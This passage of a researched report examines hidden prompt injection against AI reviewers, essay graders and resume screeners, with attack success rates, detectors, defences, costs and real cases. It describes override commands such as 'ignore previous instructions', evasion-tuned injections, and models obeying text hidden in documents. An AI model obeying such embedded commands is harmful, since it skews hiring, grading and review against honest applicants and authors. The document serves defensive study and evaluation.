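Human reviewers had given the same papers an average of 5.12, so the models' ratings were higher even without hidden text. GPT-5 was the hardest to influence, and blunt commands worked badly on it. A sentence recommending acceptance raised its rating by 0.82 points, but adding a command to ignore previous instructions reduced the gain to 0.20. The most effective fixed text looked like ordinary reviewing guidelines.

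The last column gives the highest rating from any rewriting round, and the text was normally rewritten against the same model that gave the final rating. It therefore shows what an unusually well-informed author could achieve, since real authors seldom know which model will review their paper. Results varied widely when the researchers tested rewritten text on a different model. GPT-5's rating rose by 1.04 points for text developed on Gemini, but by only 0.15 for text developed on DeepSeek.

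Zhou and colleagues tested defences with DeepSeek as the reviewer. They first asked the model to look for injected instructions and then score the paper, in one step. It detected 99 of the 100 attacks, and the average rating fell from 10.00 to 7.27, close to the 7.06 that the papers received without hidden text. But the model still rated 25 papers more than 1.5 points above their original scores and 17 more than 1.5 points below.

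Most of this problem went away when a separate detector found and removed the injected text before the reviewing model scored the paper. The detector caught 97% of attacks once the researchers told it that it was working as part of a review. Only three papers still had ratings more than 1.5 points too high, and none was more than 1.5 points too low. A screening vendor could copy this design, because injected text can't raise or lower a score if it is removed before the scoring model receives it.

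All 17 marked-down papers contained injected text, so they are not false rejections in the usual sense. Co-authors who knew nothing about the text would most likely be the ones treated unfairly. The published results don't include the detector's error rate on clean papers, so they don't show how often honest authors would be penalized.

The researchers then asked a model to write text that would escape detection. The one-step defence caught only 24 of these 100 attacks, and 30 papers ended up more than 1.5 points above their original ratings. The researchers did not repeat this test against the separate detector. A high detection rate on known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch an author who knows it exists. Schulhoff made the same criticism of guardrails.

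All these attacks relied on software that extracts the text from a PDF, including text that people can't see. A tool that had the model read an image of each page would not pick up white text on a white background, so Zhou and colleagues exclude such tools from their study. Reading pages as images could be a useful defence for vendors against hidden false qualifications as well as hidden commands.

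In a smaller study, *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025) compared hidden commands in four languages. They added white text to 484 papers accepted by the machine learning conference ICML, instructing the model to reject the paper and give it a low score. The English command lowered the average score by 6.16 points out of 10, the Japanese by 5.20, the Chinese by 4.20 and the Arabic by only 0.05. For 52.5% of all the papers, the English command changed an initial recommendation to accept into a less favorable one.

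Authors have no reason to ask for their own rejection, so these numbers don't measure how much an author would gain by cheating. Accepted papers may also have more room to fall than to rise. The study used a single Llama 3 model, which received only the first 6,000 characters of each paper. It tested no defences.

The added Arabic text hardly changed the average score, but 37% of the papers still received a different result, some harsher and some more lenient. The researchers had set the model to give the same response to the same input, so the added text must have caused these changes, even though the model was apparently not obeying it. Future experiments should therefore include a harmless sentence as a control, because researchers may otherwise count a random improvement as a successful attack.

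### Essays and exam answers

Researchers have also tested models that grade students' work, which are the closest parallel here to a tool that scores personal statements. *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades* (2024) described a method for generating text strings that inflated essay grades. The strings also worked on other essay questions and other models. A simple change to the format of the training conversations greatly reduced the effect.

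An attacker doesn't need a sophisticated method. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that adding one sentence demanding the top mark to national exam essays raised the average score by 6.43 points on a 27-point scale. Individual essays gained between 2 and 16 points. The grading prompt had no protection, so this is a worst case.

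In *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026), Li, Filippov and colleagues ran a broader test with 30 questions in four subjects, including essay writing, and 100 real student answers to each question. They assumed that students would not know the question, the marking criteria or the model in advance and would have to use the same text everywhere. One attack used commands written by people, and another had a model improve the commands using the scores they received. The last attack placed 32 invented examples of answers that had supposedly earned full marks before the student's answer.

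Across five models, the injected text raised the score in 56.9% of attempts on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best. Each kind of command succeeded against it less than 10% of the time, but it remained vulnerable to the invented examples. These imitate the sample answers that teachers often give a grading model to show it how to mark, and they contain no commands.

A warning in the prompt reduced the attacks' success rate, but it stayed above 30% for most of the models. The warning changed the scores of ordinary answers by less than 1%, a far smaller side effect than Mu and colleagues found in hiring. They had instructed the model to reject suspected cheats outright, and with only three labels, a slight change in its assessment could result in a rejection. On a finer scale, the same change might lower an honest student's score by a fraction of a mark.

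Li and colleagues also tested PIGuard, a separate model that detects injected text. It caught about 94% of the answers with handwritten commands and 78% of those with invented examples. The published accuracy figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.4% of ordinary answers. If ten students in a group of 1,000 used handwritten commands, PIGuard would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about four honest students.

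The effect on those four honest students depends on how the grader handles flagged answers. When comparing the defences, the researchers assumed that every flagged answer would get the score it deserved without the injected text. A teacher could come close to this by marking the 13 flagged answers by hand, which would take little time. If the system gave flagged answers zero instead, the four honest students would lose their marks. A hiring tool could likewise send flagged resumes to a person, but its error rate might be higher, since general-purpose detectors did poorly on the resumes that Zhang and colleagues tested.

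These experiments tested graders rather than admissions tools. Injected praise may be harder to tell from the real text in a personal statement than in an exam answer, because applicants are expected to promote themselves and there are no marking criteria to limit what a model can reasonably reward. An inflated course mark also needn't lower anyone else's, but when a university has a fixed number of places, an applicant who gets in through injected text takes a place from someone else, as in a ranking of resumes.

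## Measurements from hiring systems in use

Zhang and colleagues looked for injected text in 196,682 resumes from hireEZ, after the company had removed names and contact details. Their main detector flagged 2,030 resumes, or 1.03%. Laboratory tests can't measure how many applicants hide text or what they hide, because the researchers write or choose the injected text. Zhang's detector cost so little to run that expense can hardly explain why a vendor would go without one.

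About 83,000 of the resumes had passed through hireEZ's candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The other 113,000 came from several companies' applicant tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

### Two ways to find text that people can't see

Zhang and colleagues built one detector around rules and another around images of the pages. The rule-based detector starts with an ordinary program that examines each piece of text in the PDF. The program picks out any text that meets at least one of these conditions:

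- The font is smaller than about 4 points.
- The text is almost the same colour as the background. A computer stores a colour as amounts of red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255, and the program picks out text less than 15 units from the background. Text with the value 250 for all three colours is 8.7 units from pure white, so the program would catch it. Text with the value 240 is 26 units away and would pass this test, though it might fail another.
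- The brightness of the area around the text hardly varies, which means that the text blends into the page.
- Less than 1.5% of the area differs from the background, so the file contains text but the page shows almost no ink.

About 2% of resumes contain passages that meet one of these conditions. A language model, GPT-5 in the study, then receives only these passages and classifies each as an attempt to manipulate the screening or an accident of formatting. The detector flags a resume if at least one passage is manipulative.

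The image-based detector turns every page into a picture, extracts the text separately, and gives both to a model that can process images. The model lists any text that is in the extraction but not visible on the page, and judges whether someone hid it deliberately. Because the detector doesn't rely on a list of tricks, it can catch methods that the rules don't cover. But the model sometimes flags clearly visible text as hidden, especially in long documents, and the detector timed out on some very long resumes.

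### The manual checks

Both detectors produced a result for 62,029 resumes from the matching product. The researchers checked some of these by hand. They counted a flagged resume as containing a real injection if the suspect text was where the detector had reported it, was hard or impossible to see, and looked like a deliberate attempt to influence screening.

| Flagged by | Resumes | Checked by hand | Real injections found |
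|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image-based detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

If 60% of the 276 resumes in the second row contained real injections, the rule-based detector was right about roughly 683 of the 793 resumes it flagged, a precision (share of alarms that were correct) of 86.1%. The image-based detector's precision was 92.7%. Most of the rule-based detector's false alarms came from decorative text in the background colour, fragments of watermarks left by conversion software, and oddly formatted headers and footers. *ResumeShield* reported a precision of 100% for its own detector, possibly because the 104 computer-generated documents it was tested on lacked such clutter.

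Precision doesn't show how many injections a detector misses. Together, the two detectors found an estimated 724 injected resumes. The rule-based one caught about 94% of these and the image-based one about 77%, but both may have missed others. The researchers checked 100 unflagged resumes and found no injections, but the sample was small. If 3% of unflagged resumes had contained hidden injections, a sample of 100 would still have had a 5% chance of including none. At 61,151 resumes, 3% is more than 1,800, over twice as many as the detectors found.

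Zhang and colleagues' figure of about 1% includes false alarms and leaves out missed injections, so it isn't quite the conservative lower bound they call it. If the precision of 86.1% holds for the whole collection, about 1,750 of the 2,030 flags are real injections, or 0.89% of resumes. The true share could be slightly below 1%, or as high as about 4% if the detectors missed as many injections as the small sample allows.

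The reviewers could judge the text's purpose but not who had added it. Chen told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates without knowing they contained hidden text.

### What applicants hide, and when they started

In the older collection, the detector flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% of resumes in each half-year from 2019 to 2023. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, the share fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that applicants then became more cautious as employers became aware of the practice, but they have no direct evidence for either explanation.

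Kingery reports, by contrast, that the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. This is probably the total number of injected resumes passing through hireEZ's matching product. If that total grew sevenfold while the share fell by a third, the product must have been handling about ten times as many resumes. The increase would then reflect growth in hireEZ's business more than any change in applicants' honesty.

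Applicants hid text before employers commonly used language models to screen them. In the injections from 2019, applicants mainly hid skills, experience and phrases from job advertisements, which can fool a keyword search. Fortune (2024) described white text as an old trick that had resurfaced.

Data injection still accounted for 90.5% of the flagged resumes from the matching product and 95.7% of those from the older collection. Lists of skills were the most common kind, but some applicants copied the job requirements word for word, and one hid a professional certificate. About 60% of the few instruction injections combined several tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions and then dictating a favourable verdict. The researchers found none of the strange-looking strings that attackers can generate by computer to fool a particular model.

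These shares imply that about 140 of the 196,682 resumes contained a hidden command, or roughly one in 1,400. For a job with 200 applicants, the chance that at least one resume contains a command is about 13%, compared with the 87% given earlier for hidden text of any kind. A vendor that defends only against commands therefore leaves most hidden text unaddressed.

Applicants prefer this method even though hidden keywords did worst in most of the tests by Mu and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues think the way real systems process resumes may explain this. Many sort a resume into fields such as skills and education and match keywords before any model judges the candidate. A hidden skill can survive that process, while a command may not end up in any field. But applicants may simply be repeating an old trick. The study had no hiring decisions for the resumes, so it can't show which kind of text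 worked, or whether any of it did.

The practice is also spread fairly evenly among applicants. In the matching product, the detector flagged 1.26% of applicants with master's degrees and 1.07% of those with bachelor's degrees. Entry-level and executive candidates had above-average rates, and managers had the lowest. These differences are too small for a vendor to save much by checking only some kinds of applicants, which would also be unfair.

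The researchers take the similar rates in their two collections as a sign that the practice is widespread, but both collections came from one company, hireEZ. A current and a former hireEZ employee also co-wrote the paper. The resumes are private, so outsiders can't repeat the count on the same data, although they can run the published detectors on their own data.

### What checking costs

The rule-based detector took an average of 1.35 seconds per resume and cost about $0.0001 in GPT-5 charges, or about $20 for the entire collection. The image-based detector took nearly 25 seconds and cost $0.0134 per resume, or about $2,680 for the collection. The rule-based detector is much cheaper because it runs its rules on the vendor's own computer and sends only suspicious passages to the model.

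For a job with 200 applicants, the cheaper check costs two cents and the more expensive one $2.68. Running a detector therefore costs too little to explain by itself why a screening tool would lack one. If money is the reason, the expense must be in building the detector, maintaining it or dealing with what it finds.

Building one has also become cheaper because Zhang and colleagues published the code for both detectors. In the earlier example, a vendor with 30 customers couldn't justify spending $300,000 to develop a detector. Adapting the free code to its file converter and testing the result should cost much less, though the vendor would still need an engineer to maintain it.

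Reviewing flagged resumes probably costs more than finding them. For 100,000 resumes, the model charges are about $10. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends two minutes on each of the roughly 1,030 flags, the review takes 34 hours and costs about $1,030, which is still only a cent per resume. But the buyer's recruiters will often do this work, so a vendor may worry more about annoying its customers than about its own bill.

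Stopping injected commands can cost even less. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy tested defences at Indeed, where both worked. The company was considering using language models to label how well job seekers matched employers' criteria. Akdemir and Levy had found real resumes on Indeed with hidden commands, always in very small white type, but didn't say how common these were.

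Their test data consisted of 1,564 pairs of jobs and job seekers. For each criterion, the model gave a label from 0 to 4, where 0 meant the resume contained no evidence. An attack succeeded if it significantly reduced the share of zeros. The researchers tried ten injected texts on five OpenAI models with 24 arrangements of the prompt. The o4-mini model resisted all ten texts with no added defence. The less advanced GPT-4.1-mini did so once the prompt included explicit warnings and a defence designed for the task.

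The researchers also told the models every time that the candidate was trying to manipulate them, even when the resume was clean. This affected only o4-mini, which sometimes refused to answer. That side effect is much milder than the one Mu and colleagues found with their rule to reject cheats. But none of the ten texts was a plain list of skills, so this success covers only the rarer kind of injection.

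### General-purpose detectors

A vendor might prefer to use an existing prompt-injection detector. Zhang and colleagues tested three on 10,000 resumes, 100 of which contained injections that both of their own detectors had flagged and a person had confirmed.

| Detector | Injections found, out of 100 | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 | 58.3% |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 45.5% |
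| DataSentinel | 87 | 0.9% |

DataSentinel caught 87 of the 100 resumes that contained injections, but it must also have flagged more than 9,000 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. If it had flagged every resume, a slightly larger share of its flags would have been correct.

PromptArmor and PromptGuard had the opposite problem, partly because their developers designed them to find commands. If the 100 injected resumes had the usual mixture, only nine or ten contained a command, so the seven that PromptArmor caught may include most of the cases it was meant to catch. A vendor could install such a product, truthfully tell buyers that it screens for prompt injection, and still miss more than nine out of ten injections.

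The test can't show how much better the researchers' own two detectors are, because the researchers chose the 100 injected resumes from those that both detectors had flagged. Each detector would therefore have scored 100 out of 100.

### When nearly everyone is honest

Even an accurate detector wrongly flags a noticeable number of people when it checks many honest applicants. If the rule-based detector flags 1.03% of 100,000 resumes, at a precision of 86.1%, about 140 of the roughly 1,030 flags are mistaken, or one in seven. These mistakes affect only about one in 700 honest applicants.

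The harm from a mistaken flag depends on what the tool does next. If it deletes the hidden text and scores the rest of the resume, the flag does almost no damage, because a decorative line or a piece of watermark is irrelevant to the applicant's abilities. If it rejects everyone it flags, about 140 people lose their chance because of a template or a file converter. Employers do seem to act on suspicion. In a Greenhouse survey, 89% of employers in the UK and Ireland believed that they had turned away real candidates whose applications seemed fake or AI-generated (Kitson, 2026, *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*). The survey measured beliefs and covered more than hidden text, but it is a reason not to show employers a flag without the passage that caused it.

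A vendor could also have the image-based detector check only the resumes that the rule-based one flags. This would add about $14 to the cost of checking 100,000 resumes. In the study's sample, it would have reduced the number of flags from 793 to 517. The researchers checked 100 of those 517, and all were real injections. But it would have let through about a quarter of the real injections that the rule-based detector had caught. That trade-off might suit an employer that rejects flagged applicants, but not one that reads their resumes anyway.

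Defences that change how the model judges everyone can harm honest applicants far more. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, ten of them injectors, the strongest defence that Mu and colleagues tested stopped two or three promotions and added about 190 rejections of honest applicants. That estimate used the average effect over all four kinds of injected text. Against hidden keywords, the defence lowered the success rate only from 16.3% to 6.6%. If nine of the ten injectors hid keywords and one hid a command, as the hireEZ data suggest, the defence would stop about one promotion, lowering the expected number from about 1.8 to 0.7. It would still add about 190 rejections of honest applicants.

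This calculation is only illustrative because it combines two different populations, hireEZ's applicants and a set of LinkedIn profiles that one small model labelled. The contrast with the rule-based detector is still very large, since that detector would wrongly exclude one or two people in 1,000 even if every mistaken flag led to a rejection.

### Why other figures are so much higher

Press reports have put the share of applicants or resumes with hidden text at anything from 1% to 41%. The figures come from only a few sources, which counted different things.

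The 10% figure comes from the staffing company ManpowerGroup. In a New York Times article that The Star reprinted as *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), Max Leaming, the company's head of data analytics, said it found hidden text in around 100,000 resumes a year, roughly 10% of those it scanned with AI. Later that month, according to *Can AI 'prompt-injections' actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025), he clarified that the 10% applied to resumes scanned by a new system called Sophie, and that the share of all the company's resumes was probably a "single digit percentage".

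ManpowerGroup counted hidden text, while Zhang and colleagues counted only text that looked like manipulation. That can explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because the rules had picked out only about 2% of hireEZ's resumes even before the language model removed the innocent cases. ManpowerGroup's rules may be stricter, or its applicants may be different. Leaming also told Dodds that recruiters or resume-sending services might be adding the text. Neither article reports a manual check of how often ManpowerGroup's system is right.

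ManpowerGroup's chief innovation officer, Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, has also estimated how much white text matters. According to Fortune, he told the Washington Post that it might account for "10% or 15% of the variability" between accepted and rejected resumes. This estimate is easy to confuse with the company's figure for how many people use the trick.

Greenhouse is the source of both the lowest and the highest figures. It told the Times that 1% of the resumes it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. That figure agrees well with the hireEZ study, but neither the Times nor Dodds explains how Greenhouse arrived at it. In November 2025, Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025) reported that 41% of 1,200 American job seekers admitted to using prompt injections. Fortune (2025) repeated that number.

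| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | about 1% | Resumes with hidden text that looks like manipulation |
| Greenhouse, its own platform | 1% | Resumes with a "trick" |
| ManpowerGroup | about 10% | Resumes with hidden text, among those its new AI system scanned |
| Greenhouse, hiring managers | 22% | American managers who say they have caught an injection |
| Greenhouse, job seekers | 41% | American job seekers who say they have used one |

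The survey counted people who had ever used an injection, while the platforms counted resumes that contained one. Someone who tried it once and then sent 40 ordinary applications would count as a user in the survey, but only one of their 41 resumes would count on a platform. If everyone sends the same number of applications, the two figures agree only if people who inject text do so in about one application in 41. That is hard to believe, because injected text stays in the resume file until someone removes it.

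Chance can't explain the gap either, since the margin of error for a random sample of 1,200 is about three percentage points. Perhaps many respondents read the question broadly and said yes because they had copied visible keywords from an advertisement or had a chatbot write their resume. Greenhouse's announcement describes injections as hidden text designed to get past AI filters, but omits the question's wording and how the company found its respondents. The 41% is therefore better evidence of job seekers' willingness to trick screening tools than of how many resumes contain hidden text.

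The hiring managers' 22% is easier to reconcile with a rate of 1%. At that rate, a manager who opens 25 resumes has a 22% chance of receiving at least one with an injection. Most managers will open more than that, though they won't notice every injection. Fortune reports that 65% of managers have caught applicants using AI deceptively, but that figure includes deepfakes and reading from AI-written scripts in interviews.

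ManpowerGroup and Greenhouse must have had some way of finding hidden text to produce these counts, so hireEZ is not the only company in the business that can look for it. Greenhouse may have done so only to make an estimate, but ManpowerGroup checks resumes as they arrive. Leaming told Dodds that the company is "very, very good" at this. The Times reported that some prompts still get through and that the company discovers them only afterwards.

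## Cases: what employers, conferences and universities did about hidden text

Companies that look for hidden text rarely publish what they do to the people they catch. Scientific conferences are more open, so the fullest accounts of how people were caught and punished come from peer review.

### Eighteen manuscripts that asked for praise

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 manuscripts on arXiv, a public site where scientists post papers before journals publish them. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the site for phrases typical of such instructions and found 18 manuscripts. Ten contained only an instruction to write a positive review, three an instruction to recommend acceptance, two both instructions, and three an outline for the whole review. Under the outline,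 the model was to praise the paper's novelty and rigour and criticise only minor points, such as the formatting of figures.

Seven of the manuscripts contained the same instruction word for word, and Lin thinks the authors picked it up from one another. The idea may have started as a warning. Statmodeling's *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions* traces it to a November 2024 Twitter post and a paper the following month, both of which described the trick to expose it.

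One author decided that the hidden text was inappropriate and withdrew the paper, according to Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*. Another defended the text as a measure against "lazy reviewers" who should not have been using AI. On this view, the prompt is a trap that affects only reviewers who break the rules.

Lin doesn't accept this defence. A real trap would make the model do something that exposes the reviewer without helping the author, such as reviewing a different paper. All 18 prompts asked for praise, and a glowing review is weak evidence that the reviewer used a model, because someone who liked the paper could have written it. But Lin doesn't assume that every author meant to cheat, since some may have copied the text naively. Lin calls the practice a "questionable research practice", which is less serious than fabrication or plagiarism.

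The organisers of the machine learning conference ICML took a harder line that month, ruling that hiding a prompt to win a favourable review is scientific misconduct (quoted in Willison, 2025). ICML had forbidden its 2025 reviewers to use language models for their reviews, but the organisers held that this did not excuse the author. They compared it to trying to bribe a reviewer, which is wrong even though reviewers aren't supposed to take bribes. They expressly allowed hidden prompts meant to detect AI use. The "lazy reviewers" defence therefore fails unless the author really was setting a trap, and the wording of the prompt is usually the best evidence of that.

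ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that the organisers may reject a violator's submissions, add the violator's name to a list, and give that list to other conferences and journals that ask for it.

A hidden prompt has no effect unless a reviewer gives the paper to a model, so reviewers could have prevented any harm by reviewing the papers themselves. Conferences and journals could have compared the text in each file with the text on the page, as Lin recommends. Instead, journalists noticed the prompts after the authors had posted the manuscripts publicly. Lin's search doesn't show whether any of the 18 prompts influenced a real review. If one did, it hurt authors who were competing for the same places and had hidden nothing.

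Some conferences now use AI reviewers openly. Starting with its 2026 meeting, AAAI, another AI conference, gives every paper an AI-generated review alongside the human ones. These reviews contain no scores, which limits what someone can gain by injecting a prompt, but the organisers run the tool, so they have to protect it.

### How ICML caught its reviewers

ICML hid prompts of its own for its 2026 conference. Teachers had already hidden similar instructions in assignments, such as to use the words "Frankenstein" and "banana", to catch students who pasted the assignment into a chatbot.

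Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, who ran the scheme as officers of the conference, describe it in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026). Each reviewer worked under one of two policies. Policy A banned language models, and Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review. The organisers did not assign Policy A to anyone who had strongly preferred Policy B.

For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any model that read it to include both in the review. The list gives more than 14 billion possible pairs, so a person is very unlikely to write the right two by accident. Someone also checked every match by hand, in case the reviewer was only reporting the hidden text. The organisers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged even one review under Policy A.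 But a match shows only that the reviewer used a model at some point, not how much of the review it wrote.

The organisers found and deleted 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their authors had nominated one of the reviewers caught. They removed another 51 reviewers from the pool and deleted all their reviews, because more than half of each reviewer's reviews showed signs of a model.

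The true number of violations must be higher than the 795 detected. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. If the rate was exactly 80% and every offender copied the model's output unchanged, those detections would imply about 990 offending reviews. Many offenders will have rewritten the output or removed the instruction, especially as the method was public for almost the whole review period.

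These reviews also show that an author's hidden prompt can still do harm when AI is banned. Reviewers gave papers to models despite the ban, and the models followed the hidden instructions. An order to praise the paper might have worked on some of the same models, although they may comply more readily with a milder request for two stock phrases. The trap works only if models follow instructions in documents, which model providers are trying to prevent, so it should catch fewer people as models improve.

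### Authors and the reviewers they did not choose

An author whose paper went to one of the 506 reviewers had no say in whether the reviewer used a model. Agarwal and colleagues do not judge the quality of the flagged reviews, so nobody knows whether they were worse than the reviews the same people would have written unaided, or whether they changed any decision. The clearer harm is to confidentiality, because the reviewer had probably sent an unpublished manuscript to an outside company's model without the author's consent.

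The remedy also created problems. When the organisers deleted a review, the area chair (the researcher in charge of a group of papers) might have to find a replacement late in the process. Authors assigned to one of the 51 reviewers could lose a review the reviewer had written without any help. Agarwal and colleagues also warned that reviewers who had just lost their own papers might stop responding, which would hurt others whose papers they were reviewing.

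The most visible harm fell on the offenders' co-authors. For every paper submitted to ICML, its authors must nominate a qualified person to review other submissions in return. A doctoral student could therefore have a year's work rejected because a co-author had pasted a stranger's manuscript into a chatbot. Unlike the stranger, the student had at least some influence over the nomination, and the threat of rejection gives co-authors a reason to nominate someone careful. But they can't watch that person write reviews, and some of the rejected papers had already been fully reviewed by people who did the job properly.

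The penalty was also uneven. Of the 506 reviewers, 108 were not the nominated reviewer for any active submission, so the organisers rejected no papers because of them, although these reviewers had broken the same promise. The organisers corrected their announcement, which had originally linked all 506 to the rejected papers.

In this case the organisers could both detect and punish the misconduct, which is rare in the hiring cases, but they detected it only because they had planned to look for it.

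### The trap that caught the wrong person

NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, also hid prompts in papers submitted for its December 2026 meeting. It allows reviewers to use chatbots for background research but forbids them to upload papers, since that breaches confidentiality. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) gives two of the phrases used to identify AI-written reviews, "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper".

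Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, had eight papers to review. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which can make hidden text visible. When he found a hidden prompt in the first paper, he assumed that the authors had put it there and rejected the paper. He withdrew his objection after finding a prompt in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss the matter on Reddit.

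The researchers who wrote that first paper had hidden nothing. They had not chosen Auer or the trap, and would have had little chance of finding out why he had turned against their paper. His assumption was reasonable because ICML had declared a year earlier that hidden prompts of one kind were misconduct, and a reviewer who finds white text can't always tell who added it. Auer thinks other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason and never discovered the mistake.

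He also objects to the principle, writing that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on." Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own paper. She considers hidden prompts a poor mechanism that does not address the larger problems of peer review, and thinks people blame reviewers too much because they are "the visible point of failure."

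The organisers replied that they could not discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective. They said they were answering all reviewers who noticed one and asking them not to penalise the paper. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and shared its method with NeurIPS, said researchers had given it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews copied from a chatbot.

Shah's point is a better reply to the complaint about trust than to Auer's mistake. The organisers' replies reached only reviewers who wrote in, and a reviewer who was sure the authors had cheated had no reason to write. NeurIPS could have told all its reviewers beforehand to report hidden text and not act on it. That would have warned some offenders, but ICML caught 506 reviewers even though its method was public.

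NeurIPS may also have lacked the protection that ICML got from random pairs, if Atito's "same prompt" means that every paper carried the same phrases. An honest reviewer could easily write one of them, "The claims of the paper". Outsiders can't estimate how often this would lead to false accusations without knowing how many phrases the organisers required. The Transmitter, writing the week before ICML met in July, had no count of the reviewers NeurIPS had caught.

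### Employers who found white text

In August 2026 Paul Lee, chief executive of the Californian captioning company InnoCaption, was reviewing several hundred resumes for a legal and compliance job. One contained about 1,500 characters of white text on a white background. The text told AI systems to disregard their earlier instructions and rate the applicant as a top match, regardless of qualifications. Business Insider first reported the case in September, and People Matters retold it in English. Lee compared the trick to jumping a queue and found it especially troubling in a job that depends on integrity.

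The case establishes that a person found the text by reading the application. Neither People Matters nor a Korean account of the same story, 김 (2026), *흰 바탕에 흰 글씨” 이력서에 아예 ‘AI 비밀 메시지’ 넣어…채용담당자들 ‘발칵’*, reports what happened to the applicant or whether a screening tool had scored the resume. The text may therefore have had no effect. If a tool was used, its vendor was best placed to stop the text, and the hundreds of other applicants stood to lose from it.

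김 also describes a search for hidden prompts at Zerolook, a flight-search start-up in Zurich that had received about 350 resumes for two engineering jobs. Its chief executive put a fifth of them through an AI tool and found one hidden prompt. It instructed the model to put this application first and added that the applicant's livelihood depended on it. The applicant had relevant experience, but the chief executive barred them from applying again.

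One resume in about 70 is close to the rate that Zhang and colleagues measured, though a single case can't confirm it. Because only a sample was checked, an applicant with identical text in one of the other 280 resumes would have escaped punishment and might have got an interview. At the price of the cheaper hireEZ detector, checking all 350 resumes would have cost less than four cents in model charges.

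Recruiters disagree about how to treat hidden text. According to the Star, Natalie Park, a recruiter at the software company Commercetools, finds some almost every week and rejects the candidate each time. Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, found a command in white type when he turned all the text in a resume black. He telephoned the applicant, 23-year-old Tom Oliver, who had got the idea from TikTok. Taylor remembers the call as partly an apology and partly a laugh. Oliver didn't get the job, though Taylor said some managers see the trick as "a stroke of genius" while others see it as deceit.

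A phone call gives applicants a chance to explain hidden text, which may have come from a template or a recruiter without their knowledge. None of the applicants who spoke to reporters claimed to be innocent, but candidates rejected as soon as the text was found, as Park's were, might not learn that they had been accused of anything.

Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, hid text in his resume telling AI screening tools that he was "exceptionally well qualified". He received five interview invitations within days, but at least one recruiter rejected him after finding the text. He argued that if agencies may screen with AI, he may use it too. This argument is weaker than the "lazy reviewers" defence because employers that screen with AI usually break no promise to applicants, and a successful trick mostly harms other applicants, who did nothing to Razak.

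The Star reports that a psychology graduate applied for roughly 60 jobs with her ordinary resume and got one interview. She then added hidden praise that ChatGPT had helped her write, applied for about 30 more, and got six interviews. A medical business hired her and still doesn't know about the hidden text.

If the two batches of applications had equal chances, the second would do this well by luck about once in 200 times. But she sent the second batch later and perhaps to different kinds of employer, so the hidden text may not explain the difference. Thousands of people may also have tried the trick, and reporters are unlikely to hear from those for whom it did nothing. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) repeats a similar claim from a man on Reddit, who said that after months of failure, hidden text had got him an interview in less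 than 24 hours, but it leaves open whether the text was the cause.

### The McDonald's chatbot

A hiring product's security failures can also harm applicants when nobody is exploiting them to get a job. About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, which Paradox.ai supplies. Its chatbot, Olivia, collects applicants' details and gives them a personality test. People who want to work at these restaurants have little choice about using McHire.

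In June 2025 two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, examined McHire after reading complaints on Reddit that its chatbot, Olivia, was giving nonsensical answers. *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh, describes what followed. They first tried prompt injection, which failed, apparently because Olivia could give only preset responses. They then found a login page for Paradox.ai's staff and entered 123456 as both username and password, which made them administrators of a test restaurant.

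From there they applied for one of the test restaurant's own jobs and saw that the system fetched their application by a number, about 64,185,742. When they requested a lower number, the system sent them another applicant's name and contact details without checking whether they were allowed to see that information. Anyone with such an account could have worked down through the numbers and collected the records of more than 64 million applicants, by the researchers' count.

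Paradox.ai did not dispute the flaw, but it disputed how the incident had been described. In a statement quoted by Krebs on Security (2025), it said that the system held chat interactions, not job applications, and that the researchers had viewed only five chats containing candidates' information. It also said that nobody else had used the test account, which had been idle since 2019, and that no data had leaked. The 64 million figure therefore counts records that were accessible, not records that were stolen, and a person who applied twice may account for two of them.

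Both companies acted quickly after the researchers reported the problem to them at 5:46 p.m. on June 30. The password stopped working within two hours. According to Communications of the ACM, McDonald's said that it had ordered Paradox.ai to fix the flaw and that the fix was made the same day. By the researchers' timeline, Paradox.ai confirmed the following evening that both problems were solved. Reporting the flaw had been harder than it should have been, because Paradox.ai published no security contact and the two men had to email people at random.

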